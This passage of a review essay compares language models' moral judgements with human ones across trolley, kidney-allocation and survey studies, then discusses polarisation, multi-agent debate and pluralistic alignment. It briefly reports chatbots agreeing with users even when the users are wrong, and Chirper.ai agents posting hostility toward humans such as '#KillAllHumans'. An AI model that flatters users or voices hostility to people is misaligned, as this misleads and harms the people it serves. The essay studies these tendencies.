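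bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the test to 52 models. GPT-4 scored 0.4 for saving women over men, against 0.1 for people, and 0.5 for saving pedestrians over passengers, again against 0.1. But GPT-4o favoured the young less than people did (0.2 against 0.5), and Claude 3 Opus favoured passengers. Early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers (−0.7), and a later version favoured pedestrians just as strongly (0.7). Many models exaggerated some human preferences, but a strong preference that reverses between versions can't be an exaggeration of a stable public majority.

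Each scenario offers two options, so the scores measure how often a model takes one side. This is evidence of concentration, but the scores don't show how firm individual people are. The public's score of 0.1 for saving women could mean that nearly everyone is almost indifferent, or that 55% of people always save the women and 45% always save the men. In the second case, every person is more uncompromising than GPT-4.

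### How the format of a question creates certainty

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated Takemoto's test on a small Llama 2 model and reproduced the original results almost exactly. They then relabelled the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and nearly every preference reversed. They also found that Takemoto's scenarios distributed the factors unevenly between the two cases, so a habit of picking one label could look like a moral preference. With balanced scenarios, some models chose at random on several factors.

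Oh and Demberg conclude that the earlier findings do not hold. Their argument is strong for Llama 2 but weaker for GPT-4's largest scores. A tendency to pick one label could produce a species score above 0.9 only if nearly all the human characters appeared under that label. It could more easily explain part of a smaller gap, such as 0.4 against 0.1. The study of 52 models used the same prompts, so this tendency could also have affected its results.

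Takemoto also discarded every reply that did not pick a case, including a fifth of Llama 2's replies. Many of the discarded replies said that the model could not choose between two outcomes in which people die, which Oh and Demberg consider a good answer in principle. Discarding these replies makes a model look more decisive than it is.

Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, went further and told 14 models "You must answer", with safety filters off where possible. They used 27 versions of the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever typically saves some people at the expense of others, and compared the answers with votes on a public website, whose visitors are not a representative sample. In the original problem, with five lives against one, 73% of 15.3 million votes were for pulling the lever, and every model chose to pull it. But the researchers recorded one yes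 or no for each problem under each of ten ethical framings, and a single yes or no can't show a 73-27 split. Models that reason at length before answering were more decisive than the others, but not consistently closer to the public vote.

*Probable but Not Valid* (2026), which examines models as survey respondents, notes that how closely a model matches human opinion also depends on whether researchers use its internal probabilities, sample its replies or ask it to state a distribution.

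### Choosing who gets a kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested whether models still concentrate their answers when they can avoid choosing. In each case, taken from earlier experiments with people, two patients need the only available kidney. The first 14 cases varied the patients' ages, drinking habits and number of dependents. Each model answered the whole set 60 times.

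On average, people chose the less popular patient 17.31% of the time, while the models' averages ranged from 0.24% for Llama 3.3 to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the researchers added a coin flip as an option, people used it fairly evenly across the cases, while most models hardly ever used it. Rewording the option, for example as "Both patients deserve the kidney", made little difference for most models. The lack of a way to abstain therefore does not explain why the models' choices were so concentrated on the more popular patient.

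This comparison is between one model asked 60 times and many people asked once. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a single deployed system would also answer the same kind of question repeatedly.

In another set of cases, the models made the same choice as the public where over 90% of people agreed. Where people were divided, most models often chose the patient whom most people had rejected. They gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add and less to how long a patient had been waiting. The models' choices were concentrated and also leaned away from the public's, so the models could not have been just amplifying the public's preferences.

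Some models also followed rigid rules. In a comparison with 289 people, two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. People usually favoured the young, but could favour an older patient over a young one who drank heavily and had a history of cancer.

Models show a similar pattern on everyday dilemmas. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, along with 51,776 judgements from other users. They asked each of ten models about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it. The models matched people well when nearly all the people agreed. When people were split almost evenly, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from GPT models differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average,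 as if a 50-50 split became 84-16.

Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because a model that always gave the majority verdict would be wrong by only 0.05 on a 95-5 split but by 0.5 on an even one. The models also read shortened retellings of the posts, which may have left out details that divided the original readers. The models' reasons were also more concentrated than people's. Their ten most cited values made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

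### How strongly models judge

Rating scales can measure extremity more directly than choices between two options. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire about the view that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. Each of its nine statements concerns either *impartial beneficence* (helping strangers as readily as oneself or one's family) or *instrumental harm* (hurting some people to benefit a larger number). Answers run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the researchers averaged each model's answers over six wordings of the instructions. The human sample was 282 people, most of whom had some higher education.

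| | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| Gemma 1.1 (7 billion parameters) | 6.14 | 2.42 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 5.58 | 3.22 |
| Yi (6 billion) | 5.37 | 3.72 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion) | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |

On instrumental harm, people's average score is 0.69 below the neutral point of 4, while GPT-4's is 1.96 below and Gemini 1.5 Pro's is 2.47 below. Lower scores mean stronger opposition to such harm, so both models are more extreme than the average person. This is the clearest sign of extremity in any of these comparisons, but it is within the human range. People's scores have a standard deviation of 1.22, so if they follow a bell curve, roughly one person in seven scores as low as GPT-4 or lower.

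Averages can also make models look more extreme than they are. In *StereoTales* (2026), people and 23 models rated how harmful various stereotypes were. Individual models gave milder ratings than individual people and avoided the top rating of 5, yet the models' average ratings covered a wider range than people's. People disagreed with one another more than the models did, and when people disagree, their high and low ratings can cancel out and leave an average near the middle.

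*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared how 21 models and a representative American sample rated 116 one-sentence scenes, from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). The scenes come from moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgements to a few basic concerns. The models generally rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The gap was largest for loyalty, as in a scene where an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. American liberals show a similar pattern, so the difference is a political lean.

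The size of that lean depends on the comparison population. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) uses a related questionnaire on which 1,282 Norwegians scored loyalty, authority and purity 5 to 7 points below care and fairness, on a scale from 6 to 36. A model that puts care well above loyalty might look less unusual in Norway than in the United States. On other questions, models show no uniform lean. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026), Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues tested ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet on 12 dilemmas that 1,675 Iranians had answered in earlier studies. The models followed moral rules in some dilemmas and aimed for the best outcome in others.

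Kirgis could not establish which stage of training produced the lean. One suggested explanation is that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly. In *Right vs. Right*, Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024) found a preference that fits this explanation. They gave 20 models 1,730 dilemmas between two worthwhile values, written by two of those models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The models chose truth over loyalty in 93.48% of the cases counted, long-term over short-term benefits in 83.69%, the community over the individual in 72.37%, and mercy over justice in 68.49%.

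These percentages measure how consistently a model chooses, so they can't show how extreme its judgements are. The study has no human sample, and it counts only dilemmas in which a model gave the same answer to four versions of the prompt. If a model always chose truth in 60 dilemmas out of 100, always chose loyalty in 4 and gave mixed answers in 36, its reported preference for truth would be 94%. The study also excluded nine models whose answers varied too much. A consistent choice can also be a mild one. In one dilemma, a woman learns that her brother is cheating on his wife, and the truthful option is to urge him to confess, which is hardly extreme advice even if a model gives it every time.

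### Whether larger models are closer to people

Kirgis reports that, for almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the American average, but Marraffini and colleagues report that larger models resemble ordinary people more. Takemoto's *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) supports Marraffini and colleagues. Across 75 model versions, from 0.27 billion parameters to about a trillion, the distance from people's Moral Machine preferences fell by about 21% with each tenfold increase in size.

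Some of the conflict comes from the choice of questions. In the Greatest Good results, the small models endorsed impartial beneficence far more than people did, while the larger ones were closer to the human average. On instrumental harm, Mistral's small model was within 0.1 points of the human average, while GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro were more than a point away. The conclusion that larger models are closer to people therefore holds only for the impartial beneficence half of the questionnaire.

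A model's competence probably also affects how far its judgments are from people's. The smallest models in Takemoto's study may misread a long scenario or choose an option by its label, and either mistake would put their answers far from any consistent human preference. Larger models make fewer such mistakes. Kirgis tested mostly large commercial models, which could presumably all understand a one-sentence scene, so the differences between them more likely reflect how their developers trained them.

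The evidence for Kirgis's trend is also thinner. It comes from the positions of two to six models per company on a two-dimensional plot, and companies often change their training methods when they increase a model's size. Takemoto controlled for model family and release date, and found that date made no difference, although 95% of the models came from 2024 and 2025. But Takemoto's distance combines nine factors in one number, which can fall while a model exaggerates some of them. Giving both tests to open models of several sizes from one family would help separate these explanations.

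A close match with people may also depend on familiar wording. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), people and models gave nearly identical ratings to published moral scenarios. When the researchers reworded the scenarios, people's ratings changed much more than those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and agreement between them weakened considerably. Models may therefore match people more closely on well-known tests than on new questions.

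### Training on a small set of human decisions

Dickerson and colleagues also tried to make models judge more like people. They took 40 kidney decisions from each of 132 people, fine-tuned four open models on 30 decisions per person (3,960 in all) and tested them on the remaining ten. The best model, from Alibaba's Qwen family, predicted 58% of decisions correctly before fine-tuning and 77% afterwards. The other three improved by 15 to 17 percentage points.

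A decision tree, a simple statistical method, did slightly better than the best model when fitted to the same data. Much of the remaining error probably comes from disagreement that nobody could predict from a description of the patients. A model can also raise its score by always naming the majority's choice, so higher accuracy does not show that it captures the spread of human opinion.

In a version with a coin-flip option, the models never used it before fine-tuning but often did afterwards. Over 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. Some of this mismatch may be unavoidable, because people's indecision may itself be hard to predict. If people flipped a coin in a random quarter of cases, a model that independently flipped in a random quarter would also miss three-quarters of theirs.

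### Models that imitate survey respondents

All these comparisons concern a model's default answers. Companies and researchers also ask models to play many different people, as a cheap substitute for a survey. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested this with two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, and two Llama models. They gave the models details such as the age, education and country of real respondents to an American survey and the World Values Survey, and asked the models to answer as those people.

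The models exaggerated the differences between groups. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' real confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in a model's simulated answers. When the researchers looked for the groups most in favour of something, as a marketing team might, the models inflated the gaps between groups two to four times and picked the wrong group in 50–72% of cases. In up to 41% of cases on the World Values Survey, the models produced a division between groups that does not exist among real people. The larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one, and often more.

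Other studies find too little variety in simulated answers. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) summarises earlier evidence that simulated samples understate variation and either flatten groups or caricature them. These findings are compatible because a model can exaggerate differences between groups while reducing variation overall. Suppose two equally large groups average 4.5 and 5.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation of 2 within each group. Group membership then explains about 6% of the total variation. If a model moves the averages to 4 and 6 but cuts the standard deviation within each group to 0.3, membership explains 92%, although the total variation has fallen by almost three-quarters.

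A model's personas can therefore be divided between groups while giving similar answers within each group. Fine-tuning on survey data can partly correct this. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on an earlier round of a survey correctly ranked questions by how much people disagreed about them, but still underestimated the amount of disagreement.

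## Whether like-minded models and their users drift apart

Simulated survey respondents answer separately, but when people who share a view discuss it, they often end up with a stronger version of it. This effect, group polarisation, is the best-documented case of uniform views producing more extreme ones. Something similar might happen to language models, or to the people who talk to them.

### Like-minded groups of people

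In *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein traces the finding to J. A. F. Stoner's experiments on risk in the early 1960s. Stoner gave management students twelve problems. In one, they chose the lowest chance of success at which someone should leave a secure job for a new company. The students answered alone, agreed on an answer as a group, and then answered alone again. Twelve of thirteen groups settled on riskier answers than their typical member had given at first. Afterwards, 39% of private opinions had also moved towards risk, and 16% towards caution.

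Groups became more cautious after discussing other problems, such as whether to board a plane with severe abdominal pain. Discussion therefore tends to push a group further in the direction it already leans, rather than generally towards risk. Groups that start near the middle move least.

Political discussion shows the same pattern. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) brought together 63 citizens of Colorado. Groups from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and groups from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, separately discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative on all three issues (extremity, in the terms used for models). Opinion also became more uniform within the groups (concentration), while the gap between the two cities widened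 (division).

That experiment had no mixed groups, but a newer one did. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) measured how far each person's view lay from the midpoint of a seven-point scale, a distance of at most 3. In groups whose members all took one side, the average distance rose from 2.08 to 2.39 during discussion. In groups with members on both sides, it rose from 1.92 to 1.96, a change small enough to be due to chance. The fine-tuning experiments did not compare uniform and mixed sources, but this experiment did so with people and found that the mixed groups polarised less.

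Group discussion does not always polarise people. Sunstein notes that the political scientist James Fishkin's discussion groups do not systematically polarise, probably because Fishkin gives them briefing material with claims from each side. Fishkin's groups are also diverse, which could explain the result instead. But *The Empty Chair* (2025) cites recent work in which well-structured discussion made even like-minded groups less polarised.

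### Which causes could apply to training

The first of Sunstein's two main explanations is a one-sided pool of arguments. Members of a like-minded group each know a few reasons for their shared view, and those reasons differ from person to person. In discussion they hear one another's reasons and few opposing ones, so each leaves with a stronger case for the view.

The other is *social comparison*. People want others to see them as, say, suitably bold or suitably committed. When they learn the rest of the group is bolder than they had assumed, they adjust their position to keep their place. In some experiments, people learned what others thought without hearing any arguments, and their views still shifted about half as far as after a full discussion. Sunstein cautions that they may simply have treated other people's opinions as evidence.

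The argument pool could in principle affect a model trained on fixed data. Suppose that each of the 100 invented raters who judged road charges knows three arguments for them, and that the raters know 20 between them. A model trained on everything they wrote would encounter all 20 without any discussion. If its answers grew stronger with the number of arguments it had learned, it could support road charges more strongly than any rater did. However, the raters' texts also contain their conclusions, and a model that imitates those texts learns to conclude 6 or 7 whatever the arguments. The fine-tuning experiments on political views did not separate the effect of the arguments from that of the conclusions. Ding and colleagues found that models were more decisive on trolley problems when they reasoned at length, which would fit an argument-pool effect but has other possible explanations.

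Social comparison requires interaction, because people have to see what others in the group think and then adjust their own views. Raters who work alone can't do this, and a model trained on their finished ratings has no standing in the group to protect. Written principles may be an exception. If a company's staff draft them together, they could polarise as other groups do, and the principles would be more extreme than the staff's original views even before training began.

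### Discussions between AI agents

Models do interact when developers run several as *agents*, programs that take turns, keep a record of what the others wrote and respond to it. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, tested directly for group polarisation. They gave four agents starting opinions of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to 3, so the group's average leaned to one side, at 1.5. The agents discussed a question until they agreed, and then each gave a final rating. A group of people with the same starting opinions would be expected to end above 1.5.

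Across 24 variations of model and wording, the average moved by −0.09. In 21 of them, the group finished between 1 and 2, which looks like ordinary compromise. The discussions were short, averaging 2.5 speaking turns for four agents, so the agents had little time to exchange arguments. But when the researchers told the agents that they, the agents, preferred saying what they thought to compromising, the average rose to 6.2 turns and the ratings still stayed near the centre of the group.

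Liu and colleagues also tried to trigger the argument-pool mechanism by telling agents that they found it easier to agree with arguments they had not heard before. This raised the average by 0.19 compared with the same group without the instruction, but the estimate was too uncertain to establish an effect. An instruction not to hold the group up lowered the average by 0.23, the only clear result. The wording of the agents' descriptions also mattered. Under one version, the average moved by −0.44 without any added instruction.

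Agreement is common in other experiments too. *The Social Laboratory* (2025) ran 362 debates between agents based on a small Llama model, with a neutral moderator and no instruction to agree. The average similarity in meaning between final positions was 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven. These scores are evidence of concentration but not of extremity or moderation, because they do not show where on a scale the agents agreed.

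Adding a neutral agent to a like-minded group has had opposite effects in two studies. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found no echo chamber in debates between two Republican agents or two Democratic agents. When a neutral agent joined, attitudes became more intense in some debates, including those on illegal immigration with two Republicans and gun violence with two Democrats. Perhaps two agents that already agree have little to argue about, while a neutral one gives them someone to persuade. But in the simulations of *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), like-minded groups drifted away from the neutral point on their own, and adding a model with neutral instructions pulled them back.

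Agents can also become firmer in their views without changing sides. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) examined selected transcripts of agents acting as policy advisers. The agents rarely reversed a stated position, and discussion tended to strengthen their initial leanings. In one case, they settled on a stricter enforcement plan, with automatic penalties, after many rounds of discussion. This resembles group polarisation more closely than anything in Liu and colleagues' results, but how often it happens can't be judged from selected transcripts. The review in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) describes some earlier studies that found human-like polarisation when agents interacted in networks, and another that found debating agents converged.

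The difference probably depends a lot on the instructions. Telling an agent to play a committed partisan encourages it to keep its position, while telling it to reach agreement encourages it to compromise. Experimenters choose those instructions, so the results are weak evidence of how models behave when nobody has assigned them a side.

### A social network of AI agents

Hashemi and Macy (2026) observed agents over a much longer period in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics in Large Language Model Agents*. They studied Chirper.ai, a social network similar to X on which every user is an AI agent. Most agents begin with a *backstory*, a short description of a character, and then post, reply and follow one another without human involvement. They collected seven million English posts by about 32,000 agents between April 2023 and May 2024.

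They had a model label political posts as liberal, conservative or moderate, then selected agents with at least five political posts and a clear lean. This left 1,678 liberal agents and 310 conservative ones. They compared the links between these agents with figures from earlier studies of human networks:

| Measure | People | Chirper agents |
|---|---|---|
| Polarisation: how far an average user's links favour one side (0 = balanced) | 0.33–0.42 | 0.78 |
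| Assortativity: preference for linking to one's own side (0 = chance, 1 = total) | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Links between opposing sides, as a multiple of the number expected | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Links within a side, as a multiple of the number expected | 1.40 | 1.23 |

Hashemi and Macy conclude that the agents cluster less than people but are more polarised. However, the polarisation figure depends heavily on the makeup of the sample, because about 84% of the selected agents were liberal. The observed figure was 0.78, where 1 means that every link is to the same side. If the agents had linked to one another at random, an average agent's links would have been 84% liberal and the figure would have been about 0.69, which is not much lower.

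Links between the two sides were rare, but they would also be rare if conservative agents had few links of any kind. Assortativity is a better measure of division because it accounts for the number of links each side has, and it was far lower among the agents than among people. The network is therefore clearer evidence of a strong liberal lean than of two opposed camps.

The agents showed more signs of division about humans. When the researchers scored each agent's posts about people from −1 (hostile) to 1 (favourable), the scores clustered at the two ends. Hashtags included both #KillAllHumans and #SaveHumanity. But each score is an average over an agent's posts, so an agent that posted only once and took a side would land at one end.

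Interaction seems to have had some effect. Agents' posts became less like their backstories over time, and the similarity between linked agents grew sixfold in a year. But backstories still mattered more than neighbours for opinion. In balanced samples, a program given only an agent's backstory scored 80 out of 100 at predicting that agent's attitude to humans and 64 at predicting its political side. Adding the neighbours' posts and opinions raised these scores to 83 and 69. The study is observational, and Hashemi and Macy do not claim to have identified causes.

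### Reddit after ChatGPT

Models could also affect how far apart people's views are. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) looked for a change in r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They analysed 6.9 million posts and comments by about 334,000 authors.

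To separate the effect of the release from seasonal changes, the researchers used a *difference-in-differences* design. They measured how comments changed after 30 November 2022 and subtracted the change after the same date in 2021. To use invented numbers, if conservative authors moved 0.004 to the right in the first winter with ChatGPT and 0.001 in the winter before, the estimated effect would be 0.003. The method also compares each author's comments with their own earlier ones.

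The researchers scored each comment's politics from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative) by checking which party's members of Congress used its phrases more often in 2021. Democrats favoured "gun violence", for example, and Republicans favoured "illegal immigrants". After the release, comments by liberals moved 0.003 to the left and those by conservatives moved 0.003 to the right. Wang and colleagues calculate that this shift would move a typical partisan comment into the most extreme 30% on its side, because most comments score very close to zero.

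Over the same period, comments became slightly more civil. Toxicity fell by about 0.002 from an average of 0.173, and a measure of hostility fell by about 0.004 from an average of 0.504.

Wang and colleagues attribute both changes to the way chatbots write. When asked to help with a reply, ChatGPT tends to affirm the post politely. This makes the reply more partisan if the post comes from the user's own side, and more moderate if it comes from the other side. The first effect was stronger, so the two camps moved apart while their language became calmer. Hostility also declined in comments that the researchers classified as human, which they take as a sign that the forum's norms had changed.

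Some details support this account. The political shift was about four times as large among less active authors, whose comments also became longer and more predictable, as AI-written text usually is. The researchers found no similar polarisation when they repeated the analysis with false release dates three weeks, six months or a year earlier. This makes the November 2022 midterm elections a less likely cause, although it does not rule out events after the release, such as the fight over the House speakership in January 2023.

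Identifying AI-assisted comments is the weakest part of the study. The researchers used a detector from 2019 and labelled the lowest-scoring 30% of comments as AI-assisted, a cut-off they chose for convenience. The detector gave the average comment only a 28.6% chance of being human-written, yet three of the four three-month periods in the sample ended before ChatGPT existed, so it must have mistaken much human writing for machine writing. The main result does not depend on the detector, but the explanation based on affirming replies does. Comment length may also be a problem. Longer comments have more room for partisan phrases, so commenters who merely wrote more could appear to have become more partisan.

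The researchers stress that they measured what people posted, and that those people's beliefs may not have changed. The data also end in March 2023, when ChatGPT's users were early adopters of a much weaker model.

### A model with one moral outlook

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested people's beliefs more directly in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. They built two chatbots from GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules, such as never harming an innocent person, and one that argued from utilitarianism.

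In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone again. In half the dilemmas, a harmful act would produce a better outcome overall, and in the other half it would not. Someone who rejects harm in both halves is following rules, while someone who accepts it only when it improves the overall outcome is weighing consequences. The researchers used these patterns to calculate a separate score for each tendency.

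Each chatbot strengthened the tendency it argued for. Right after the discussions, the group that had talked to the rule-based model scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on following rules than the other group. The group that had talked to the utilitarian model scored 0.98 higher on weighing consequences. Two weeks later, these gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues take this as evidence that people had internalised the arguments. But the dilemmas were the same each time, so some participants may have remembered their earlier answers.

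The second experiment tested whether the effect spread to politics. The researchers randomly assigned 274 Americans to discuss the dilemmas with the rule-based model, discuss them with the utilitarian model, or judge them alone as a control. Everyone then rated 11 policies that the chatbots had not mentioned. The rule-based model strengthened people's attachment to rules, which in turn lowered their support for policies as different as abortion rights, compulsory vaccination and gun restrictions. Agreement fell in this way for ten of the policies, and willingness to vote for them fell for all 11. The utilitarian model had no such effect on any of them. The researchers suggest that people who focus on rules are wary of endorsing any change that might do wrong, whereas people who weigh consequences can disagree about what the consequences would be.

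These *indirect effects* combine how much the model changed people's moral scores with how strongly those scores correlated with opposition to a policy. They do not establish that overall support was lower than in the control group. The rule-based model also made people less utilitarian, which could have raised support for some policies.

If everyone used the rule-based model, its influence would move the whole population in one direction, which might concentrate opinion but would not divide it. Division would require different groups to use models with different outlooks. Nearly all of the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested favoured the same values in English, so most users are probably being pushed in the same direction, whichever company they choose.

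### How agreement could divide users

A single model can still divide its users if it agrees with each of them. In an early test of such agreement, *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) turned 333 tweets about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism into plain statements of opinion and sent them to five chatbots, including ChatGPT with GPT-3.5. On average, the chatbots agreed 3.02 times as often as they disagreed, with a range from 1.63 to 6.22.

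A chatbot could also agree often because it happened to share the opinions. Of the statements, 199 were in favour of their topic and 134 were against, so a model that always took the favourable side would have agreed about 1.5 times as often as it disagreed. The average ratio was well above that, but the lowest was only just above it. A stronger test would show the same model opposite opinions on one question and count how often it agreed with both.

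All five chatbots are now obsolete, but the tendency has persisted. Wang and colleagues cite research published as recently as 2026 in which models affirm users' views even when those views are wrong. It is less clear how far the newest models agree with opposite political opinions.

A chatbot that agrees with its users does not necessarily make them more extreme. Suppose one user rates their support for road charges at 3 out of 10 and another rates theirs at 7. If the chatbot only repeats each user's view, the two stay four points apart, although they may miss conversations that would have brought them closer. If it also gives each user new arguments for their view, as a like-minded group would, they might move to 2 and 8. The chatbot's answers to the two users would still average 5, so the average would not show the division.

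This kind of division does not require homogeneous training data, and recruiting raters with different politics might not prevent it. Suppose that every rater prefers answers that affirm the view in the prompt. If all the raters are conservative, their choices are equally consistent with taking the conservative side and with agreeing with the user. If half are liberal, only agreeing with the user is consistent with all the choices. A politically mixed panel could therefore teach a model to agree with everyone more reliably than a uniform panel would, and preference training would amplify whatever the raters consistently chose. Steerable pluralism differs from this because the model adopts a perspective that the user has asked for.

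A more direct remedy is to change how the model responds during a conversation. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes an experiment, begun in September 2025, in which American Democrats and Republicans discussed political issues with a chatbot. Some conversations broke partisan expectations by presenting participants with disagreement from their own side or agreement from the other. According to the paper, this reduced polarisation, without any change to the people who had supplied the model's training data.

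## What pluralistic alignment means and why people argue for it

Pluralistic alignment aims to make AI models serve people whose values differ. Developers can change a model's training data or, as in the experiment on partisan expectations, change only how it responds. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a study of the field's most cited papers, describes a recent "pluralist turn" towards this aim. But researchers mean several things by pluralism, and only some of those meanings give developers a reason to recruit more varied raters.

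### Values that conflict and people who disagree

One meaning comes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*, he denied that all true answers to moral questions are compatible. Liberty can conflict with equality, and mercy with justice, even when everyone understands both values correctly. Choosing one then means giving up some of the other. Berlin called such values *incommensurable*, apparently meaning that they have no common measure, so nobody can rank them in the abstract.

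John Rawls, whose method the Delphi team had borrowed, argued that people who reason well and in good faith will go on disagreeing about religion, morality and how to live. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, he calls this "the fact of reasonable pluralism" and treats it as a basic feature of democracy. It led him to the standard that a society's most basic rules must be ones that everybody they bind could reasonably accept, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* explains. The standard doesn't require that people have actually consented to the rules or that the rules follow from the true moral theory.

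Either view could be right even if the other were wrong. Someone who must choose between telling a painful truth and protecting a friend faces Berlin's problem without disagreeing with anyone. People could also disagree forever, as Rawls expected, even if one moral theory were true. Larmore (1994) separates the two ideas in *Pluralism and Reasonable Disagreement* and calls Rawls's use of the word "pluralism" misleading.

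Using varied raters to produce training data helps with Rawls's problem but not with Berlin's, because a reward model gives each answer a single score whoever the raters are. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that if Berlin is right, no consistent scoring of outcomes can fully represent human values, and that weighting values and adding them up hides the conflict between them. This is a good argument against treating a reward score as a complete account of what matters, but a weaker one against using scores at all, since a model has to give some answer and Berlin himself expected people to balance values case by case. He would have objected more to a fixed priority among values, and the models that Yuan and colleagues tested came close to having one in their preference for truth over loyalty.

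Neither view is relativism, although *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* describes pluralism as recognising that values are "culturally relative". Berlin believed that some values are valid for everyone and that people share a basic sense of good and evil.

### From reasonable disagreement to fair procedures

Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, applies Rawls's view to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argues that even if a developer discovered the true moral theory, evidence and argument would not persuade everyone else, so building powerful AI on that theory would impose one group's values on the rest. He therefore thinks the main task is to find a fair method of choosing principles for AI when people disagree about morality. He considers three such methods.

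One approach is to look for an *overlapping consensus*, a set of principles that people with different outlooks all support for their own reasons. Human rights are the leading candidate. Some people support them because they hold life sacred, others because rights tend to promote welfare. But the rights with the widest support, such as protection from violence, mostly rule actions out and give an AI system little guidance on what to do. Rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. Gabriel also cites an analysis of 84 codes of AI ethics, which found that the codes converged on principles such as fairness and transparency. But the codes differed on what those principles required, and the largest share of them came from companies.

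Another method is Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel suggests that they would want AI to be safe, probably want humans to keep some control over it, and perhaps insist that it bring the greatest benefit to the worst-off.

The third method combines individual views, either by adding up preferences or through voting and discussion. Gabriel calls the obstacles to adding up preferences "formidable". People's preferences are often inconsistent, and the economist Kenneth Arrow and his successors proved that every rule for combining rankings breaks at least one very mild requirement for a reasonable rule. Gabriel is more hopeful about democratic decisions, because people who have voted for a principle have endorsed it.

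Pooling a diverse panel's ratings most resembles adding up preferences, the method Gabriel doubts most. The veil of ignorance does not require a panel, and in theory a like-minded group could apply it well. His argument therefore supports fair procedures, and diverse data only where such a procedure requires them.

### Three forms of pluralism in a model

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines what a pluralistic model would do but leaves open whose values a model should follow. In its notation, *M* is the model, *x* is a question and *y* is an answer.

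- *Overton pluralism* means presenting every reasonable answer: *M*(*x*) = *W*(*x*), where *W*(*x*) is the set of all reasonable answers to *x*. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Developers may add restrictions, for example for safety.
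- *Steerable pluralism* means adopting a perspective on request. For every perspective *a* in a permitted set *A*, the response *M*(*x*, *a*) faithfully reflects *a*.
- *Distributional pluralism* means giving each answer as often as a chosen population *G* gives it: *P*_M(*y* | *x*) = *P*_G(*y* | *x*).

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the last equals sign with "approximately equal", because researchers can only estimate a population's views. It also points out that each form needs its own evidence. If a model changes its answer when a user asks for a conservative view, that shows it responds to the request, but not that conservatives would recognise the view as theirs.

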